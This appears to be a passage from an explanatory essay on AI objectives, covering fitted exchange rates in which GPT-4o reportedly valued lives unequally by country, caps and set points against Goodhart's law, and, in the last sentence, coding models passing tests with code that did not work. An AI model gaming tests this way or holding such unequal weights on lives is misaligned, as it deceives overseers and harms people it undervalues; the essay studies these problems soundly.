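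utility of N units = a log N + b

Here a and b are estimated from the model's choices. Comparing two curves gives an exchange rate. Suppose a is 1 for lives in two countries, while b is 0 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Since log 2 is about 0.69, two lives in the first country are worth one in the second. The researchers found that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

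An objective can have sensible diminishing returns and still give goods indefensible weights. Diminishing returns determine how quickly extra units of a good lose value, while the exchange rates between goods depend on their weights.

The curve can also have the wrong shape. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling adds the same amount, so going from one million lives to two million is worth the same as going from one life to two. Diminishing returns make much less sense for lives than for potatoes. A person who has plenty of potatoes gains little from another, but the millionth person has as much to lose as the first. A maximiser with this objective would not endlessly pursue one kind of life, but it would undervalue people in large groups. The researchers chose the logarithmic form before fitting it, so the fit alone doesn't show that models value lives this way.

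It is also unclear how stable such values are. A model that must choose between two options will give an answer even if it has no settled preference, and the fitted curve can make weak tendencies look like a firm exchange rate. Northen and Wang's results are a reason for caution, because their scores depended on the software and on how they asked for an answer. Before treating an exchange rate as part of a model's values, researchers should check that it still holds when they reword the question, swap the order of the options and let the model treat all lives as equal. Even then, they would need to test it against what the model does when its choices have consequences.

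### What a limit changes

Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* that having more objectives makes Goodhart's law more of a problem only when the objectives have no limit and the designer adds them up linearly. A set point marks when there is "enough" of each thing.

Caps and set points are a good answer to the endless pursuit of one total, because the agent gains nothing by sacrificing something else to push a quantity past its cap or set point. In the model feed, set points of 5 for revenue and quality would have stopped the system at the best feed, even though the objective left out diversity and well-being. But the designer would have had to choose the right level. Set points of 7 would have allowed the target to fall to 16, below where the first feed started.

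A set point can also leave an agent with a reason to keep using resources. Noise keeps the level from ever being exactly right, so the agent might use a lot of resources to correct tiny errors. BioBlue's rules weaken this incentive by imposing no penalty within 10 units of the target.

None of these limits corrects a bad measure. Suppose the government pays reserve managers to keep the census count near 500 instead of as high as possible. They no longer have a reason to overstock the land, but a manager with only 300 animals can still meet the target by trucking in another 200 for the day of the census.

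In the even simpler case of the coding models, the reward was already capped at 1, but shortcuts could still spread because code that passed the tests without working earned as much as code that worked.
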